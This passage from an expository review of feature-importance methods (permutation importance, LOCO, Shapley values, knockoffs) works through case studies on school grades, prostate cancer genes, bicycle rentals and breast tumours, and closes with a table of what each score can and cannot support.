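The resulting curve rises clearly only between grades 8 and 17 (on a scale from 0 to 20), and the intervals outside that range are wide. The intervals assume that the learning procedure is unbiased, which nobody can test without knowing f*. The shifted copies also assume that a pupil's other characteristics would be just as typical of someone with a grade three points higher.

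The third step rules out some popular scores. Plain permutation importance fails it when features are strongly dependent, since models that agree in every possible case can have very different scores. Conditional permutation importance passes. From the covariance formula given earlier, its value for f̂ differs from its value for f* by at most

2√(LOCO × excess risk)

where LOCO is the feature's population value and the redraws come from the right distribution. For the model ½x1 + ½x2 in the running example with ρ = 0.99, the limit for X1 is 0.02. Plain permutation importance is off by about 1.5 in the same model.

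Freiesleben and colleagues also match common questions with existing methods. To measure how much worse predictions would be without a feature, they suggest conditional permutation importance, which the analyst must halve when the loss is squared error. They knew of no method for finding the realistic conditions under which a particular outcome would occur.

A model is not always the best way to answer a question. The researcher could have plotted mathematics grades against Portuguese grades directly. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model mainly when features are easy to collect and outcomes are not, so that the model can predict the missing outcomes. They advise against it when another method gives a more reliable answer. Questions about images are harder even to pose, because scientists ask about objects, while the features are pixels.

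### Opaque models and understanding

Philosophers disagree about how much a model that nobody fully understands can teach us about the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity.

Sullivan's simplest case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins lie on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but it explains a real city's segregation only if there is evidence that such preferences drive people's moves there. Running the model on a computer instead of a chessboard doesn't change this.

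Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that the frequency of tests was uninformative because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to test.
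- The last one guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man in 91% of pairs, and a gay woman from a straight woman in 83%. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although the network also picked up grooming and conventions for profile pictures.

The last case shows two gaps that a scientist has to close, one between the fitted model and f* and the other between f* and the mechanism. More photographs and better training would narrow only the first. Even a perfect estimate of f* would reflect how people groom themselves for dating sites, so no confidence interval for an importance score could support the hormone theory.

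Sullivan's defence of opaque models is weaker where it relies on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Sullivan considers these maps enough to show broadly how a model works. But in the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, five attribution methods barely distinguished networks that had learned a shortcut from those that had not. If a scientist can't tell which regularity a network has learned, it is unclear which link between the model and the phenomenon needs evidence.

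In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan treats machine-learning models as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats them as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without giving the mechanism behind them. Jensen's description fits the regression function better, because a toy model such as Schelling's board for studying segregation resembles no actual city, whereas the distance between f̂ and f* is a definite quantity that shrinks as the model improves.

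*Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black box problem at all. It argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it only as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision. Treating interpretability as the goal can make them overlook other ways to achieve those ends. For example, the generalised covariance measure can show that a blood marker is related to survival beyond what the other features explain, without anyone having to interpret the two models it uses.

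### Prediction is easier than attribution

Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, distinguishes predicting new cases, estimating the regression surface and attributing the outcome to particular features. Prediction is the easiest of the three to do well. For example, with 25 observations from a normal distribution, the sample median has a mean squared error 57% higher than the sample average when each is used to estimate the distribution's mean. The median's error is only 2% higher when they are used to predict the next observation, because most of that error comes from the new observation's own random variation.

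Efron's main example uses the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. A random forest trained on half of the men misclassified one of the other 51. It gave positive importance to 348 genes, all those it had used for a split. Efron removed the top-ranked genes and refitted the forest.

| Genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
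| Errors among 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without any of the original 348 genes, the forest made no errors and produced a new list of 364 important ones. After Efron removed those too, it made one error. Many genes are weakly related to the cancer, and the forest can combine them in many ways.

Efron concludes that the importance scores can't be used for attribution. A biologist who took the first list as the genes behind prostate cancer could not have defended that choice over the second list. However, removing a group of genes and refitting is also an importance calculation, a LOCO for groups. It shows that an accurate diagnosis doesn't require the 348 genes, but leaves open whether f* depends on any of them, since 51 test cases are too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

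Efron also split the men by identification number instead of at random. The forest then misclassified 12 of the 51 men with the highest numbers (24%), and a boosted model misclassified 14. Efron suspects that the laboratory's methods changed slightly during the study. If so, the two halves come from different populations with different regression functions. The five-step procedure assumes that all cases come from one distribution, and a random split hides any violation of that assumption.

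Traditional models can have the same problem. A logistic regression that predicted deaths among very ill newborns had an error rate of 20% in its first year and 22% in the next. Efron conjectures that algorithms built from many weak predictors are more vulnerable, but does not compare the two systematically. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution by Bradley Efron*, see more of a continuum between the old methods and the new.

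### Bicycle rentals

The bicycle data of Ewald and colleagues cover 731 days and 12 features, including the weather, the season and the number of days since the start of 2011. The random forest explained 90% of the variance in daily rentals on test data, with a typical error of 623 bicycles. Permutation importance and LOCO ranked the features differently.

From the LOCO ranking, Ewald and colleagues conclude that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are each associated with rentals even when all the other features are known. (Their introduction, however, puts humidity and the day count among the top six for both methods.) This can't be right for season, month and weekday, because the day count determines the date, which determines all three. They add nothing once the day count is known, so they are noise features with a population LOCO of exactly zero.

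The theorem that Ewald and colleagues apply requires the best possible predictor, both with and without the feature, and the forest is not that good. A tree would have to split the day count in about 200 places to identify weekends from it alone, and splitting on weekday is much easier. A positive LOCO for weekday therefore means that forests fitted to this many days predict better with that feature. This is a fact about the learning procedure rather than the true regression function, though it would be useful to a rental company deciding which features to give its model.

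The conclusion may well be correct for wind speed and weather, which the date does not determine. But the ranking alone does not establish this, because it has no intervals.

The permutation ranking shows which features this forest relies on. Shuffling puts January temperatures on July days, so part of each score may come from predictions for days that never occur. Ewald and colleagues rightly warn that features with high scores may only share information with other features, or may not be associated with rentals at all. A researcher can test directly whether temperature is associated with rentals when the other features are ignored, as they also suggest.

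Neither ranking gives much information about later years. If the test days were scattered among the training days, the forest could use the day count to copy the level of rentals on neighbouring days. But for any day after the data ends, every tree would treat the day count as if it were the last one in the data.

Their simulation shows that the warning about permutation importance also applies to very accurate models. They generated 10,000 cases in which X1 and X2 were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome. X4 was a slightly noisy copy of X3, and

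Y = X4 + X5 + X4X5 + error

A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in test data, but it included the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which is close to zero in every real case. Shuffling X1 raises the squared error by about 0.26 through that term alone, roughly 25 times the model's original error.

They describe X5 as the only feature associated with Y given all the others, and their LOCO results seemed to confirm this. But X4 is a signal feature too. Its population LOCO is 0.02, against 2.01 for X5, so it is almost invisible on a chart scaled to the largest score. The noise variance is only 0.01, so leaving out X4 would still triple the error of the best predictor.

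### Two types of breast tumour

Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve feature-importance methods to data on 461 breast tumours, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. They kept 300 features: the activity of 150 genes and the levels of 100 microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) and 50 proteins. A random forest predicted tumour type moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers divided each method's scores by their total, so that only the relative sizes mattered, and looked for the main differences between the resulting profiles.

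Eighty percent of the variation was between methods that concentrated importance on a few features and methods that spread it over many. A further 14% appeared to separate methods that test for conditional association from methods that describe the shape of the fitted function. The study did not list the features selected under each notion of relevance, but three features show how the conclusions change.

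| Feature | Shape of the fitted function | Association given the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-catenin (a protein) | Predicted probability changes abruptly with it; high integrated gradients | Not detected by knockoffs |
| MIMAT0000267 (a microRNA) | Nearly flat partial dependence curve | High under knockoffs and the lasso |
| E-cadherin (a protein) | Modest importance | Modest importance |

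A researcher who used only integrated gradients would study beta-catenin further, while one who used only knockoffs would choose the microRNA instead. Both choices are defensible. The forest's predictions change sharply with beta-catenin, but there is no sign that it adds information beyond the other 299 features. The microRNA may add such information, although the forest's average prediction hardly changes with it.

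Biology helps explain the results for the two proteins. Pathologists already use the loss of E-cadherin to recognise lobular tumours, and beta-catenin binds to E-cadherin at the cell membrane, so the two tend to disappear together. Once E-cadherin is known, beta-catenin may add little. E-cadherin, the established marker, does not top every ranking, because any method that measures what a feature adds to the others gives a low score to one with a close substitute.

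Correlation and the risk-based methods, such as LOCO, spread importance over many features, whereas MinShap gave every feature a score of zero. Raskutti and colleagues suggest that the spread-out profiles mean that most features are related to the tumour type or help to predict it. LOCO's profile has a simpler explanation. Half of the features had a correlation of at least 0.72 with some other feature, so removing one usually increases the prediction error only slightly. The estimates are also noisy because the test set had only about 138 tumours, around 30 of them lobular. Dividing the absolute scores by their total turns that noise into a profile spread over all 300 features.

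The comparison also varies both the notion of relevance and the model. LOCO used boosted trees, while integrated gradients and partial dependence described the forest, so some of the disagreement may come from the models.

### How published studies read the scores

Freiesleben and colleagues cite studies of crop yields, personality traits and seasonal rainfall that used such methods to find predictive features. They observe that researchers know they are describing a model but often imply that their findings hold for the world. Ewald and colleagues cite a survey in which practitioners from industry and science chose between explanation methods mainly on superficial grounds, such as a method's year of publication or whether its output matched their intuition. Someone who picks a method because its output matches their intuition can't use that output as evidence for the intuition.

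The study of dating photographs went further and used a predictive model to support a causal theory. A subtler mistake appears in current work on models that predict how cells respond to switching off a gene. Raskutti and colleagues point out that almost any such intervention changes cells in some common ways. A model can therefore look accurate after learning only these common changes, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it has learned what each gene does.

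These examples show that the mistakes occur, but not how often. The survey by Méndez Isla and colleagues doesn't show that either, because it counted techniques, not conclusions. The bicycle example suggests that the mistakes are easy to make, since it comes from a guide written to prevent them.

### What a paper may write

The table applies to a study that predicts patients' survival time from a blood marker and other features. It assumes squared error, a representative sample and, except for MDI, scores computed on new cases with an allowance for sampling error. None of the scores alone can show that raising the marker would lengthen survival. That claim needs a randomised experiment or causal assumptions.

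| Score | A paper may write | Further assumptions | It may not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone predictive value above zero | "The marker alone helps to predict survival." | None; any model that beats the population mean is enough | "The marker adds to what age and medical history tell us." |
| Positive permutation importance | "This model relies on the marker." | None | "The marker is associated with survival." |
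| Positive conditional permutation importance | "Average survival varies with the marker among patients who are otherwise alike on the measured features." | The new values come from the right conditional distribution | If the score is zero: "The marker adds nothing." |
| LOCO | "Without the marker, the best prediction is worse by about this much." | Both fitted models are close to the best predictors | "We can discard all the features with low scores." |
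| Positive Shapley importance | "The marker helps to predict survival when we know some set of the other features, or none." | The predictions for every set of features are close to the best ones | "Average survival changes with the marker when all other features stay fixed." |
| MDI | "The forest used the marker to reduce its error on the training data." | None | "The marker matters more than sex, which has a lower score." |
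| Partial dependence curve | "The model's average prediction rises with the marker when the other features keep their population distribution." | None | If the curve is flat: "The marker makes no difference to any patient's prediction." |
| Selection by knockoffs | "Our procedure keeps the average share of false discoveries below 10%." | The analyst knows the joint distribution of the features | "This marker has a 90% chance of being a true discovery." |
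| Interventional SHAP value | "The marker accounts for this much of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average." | The reader accepts Shapley's rule for dividing credit | "A slightly higher marker would raise this patient's prediction." |
| Observational SHAP value | "Knowing this patient's marker shifts the prediction we expect by this much, averaged over the orders in which we could learn the features." | The analyst has the right conditional distributions | "The model uses the marker." |
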